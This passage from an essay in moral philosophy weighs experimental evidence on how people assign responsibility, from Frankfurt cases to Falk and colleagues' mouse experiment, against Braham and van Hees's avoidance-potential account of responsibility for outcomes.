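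Beckers discusses experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado on what an agent can expect of others. When either of two people's actions was enough for an outcome, participants held the person acting in character more responsible, as with the sniper whose partner rarely shoots. When both actions were necessary, they held the person acting out of character more responsible. The chance of making a difference explains both results. If one action is enough, the reliable person can expect the other not to act, so the outcome depends on the reliable one. If both are necessary, the unreliable person can expect the other to act. Avoidance potential explains only the second result, because when either action is enough, both people face the same scores of 0 and 1.

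A person can also change what others do. In three experiments, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, found that people assign more responsibility to group members who can influence others, and more still if those members know they can. Braham and van Hees's formula uses the same probabilities for the others' strategies whatever the agent does, so it can include influence only if the modeller writes the others' reactions into their strategies, as with Black's plan to step in if Jones refuses.

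### Frankfurt's case outside philosophy

Frankfurt relied on readers agreeing that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. In *Frankfurt and the Folk* (2011), Jason Miller and Adam Feltz presented stories of this kind to lay people. Respondents tended to hold the agents responsible and blameworthy for both actions and consequences that the agents could not have avoided.

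This counts against van Inwagen's principle of possible prevention as a description of ordinary judgement. It doesn't decide between Frankfurt's view and that of Braham and van Hees, who also hold Jones responsible but think he had an alternative. A study that could decide between the two views would need a case like the involuntary blush, in which Jones has no other option he could choose. It would also have to check that respondents accepted this, because people who read that a murderer had no alternative may still imagine him having one.

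### Does the account describe "folk ethics"?

Braham and van Hees present their account as systematizing "folk ethics", the judgements about responsibility that people ordinarily make. The evidence supports the part of the account that distinguishes it from van Inwagen's principle and from guaranteed prevention. People blame someone for contributing to a harm that would have happened anyway, and they don't excuse a whole group just because no member could have stopped it.

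The evidence gives less support to avoidance potential itself. Where the two can be separated, the amount of blame or credit tends to depend on a person's chance of making a difference to the outcome as well as the chance of being among its causes. Beckers's degree of responsibility includes both and is closer to how people assign blame and credit, but even that measure gives no responsibility to the voter who chose the unequal split and lost. Braham and van Hees could reply that regimenting ordinary judgements means tidying them up, and that punishing a failed attempt isn't the same as holding someone responsible for an outcome. That is reasonable, but the more judgements they set aside, the less support they can draw from the rest.

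A direct test would need a case in which the choice that best prevents the harm is not the one that makes a person least likely to be among its causes. In the mouse experiment and the Zurich votes, one choice did both. The two choices differ in the variant of Beckers's bomb in which you, Ana and Bruno each control a switch, because turning yours on makes an explosion certain but makes you less likely to be one of its causes. People would probably blame whoever turned the switch on. If they did, avoidance potential would be wrong about ordinary judgement in a case where the two choices differ.

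### How people blame and how they should

Even a perfect match with ordinary judgement wouldn't show that the account is correct, since people can blame unfairly. Wu and Gerstenberg describe a psychological model on which a driver who hits a pedestrian is less responsible if he always speeds, because it is harder to imagine him driving slowly. Experiments confirming that people judge drivers this way would give us no reason to excuse habitual speeders. Braham and van Hees don't accept this excuse for a sniper who is determined to kill. A survey couldn't show that they are wrong, and it couldn't settle which alternatives are eligible, because eligibility depends on what we may demand of people, not on what people usually demand of each other.

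People also act on excuses they know are bad. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer of Enron, who went to prison after helping to conceal the company's losses. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

Falk and colleagues recommend that organisations make individual members responsible for what they do. Their recommendation supports Braham and van Hees's rule on practical grounds, whether or not most people already accept the rule. If people do more harm when they think they can't prevent it, a rule that still holds each of them responsible gives them a reason to refuse. In the groups of eight, the mice would have been saved only if all eight members had refused.
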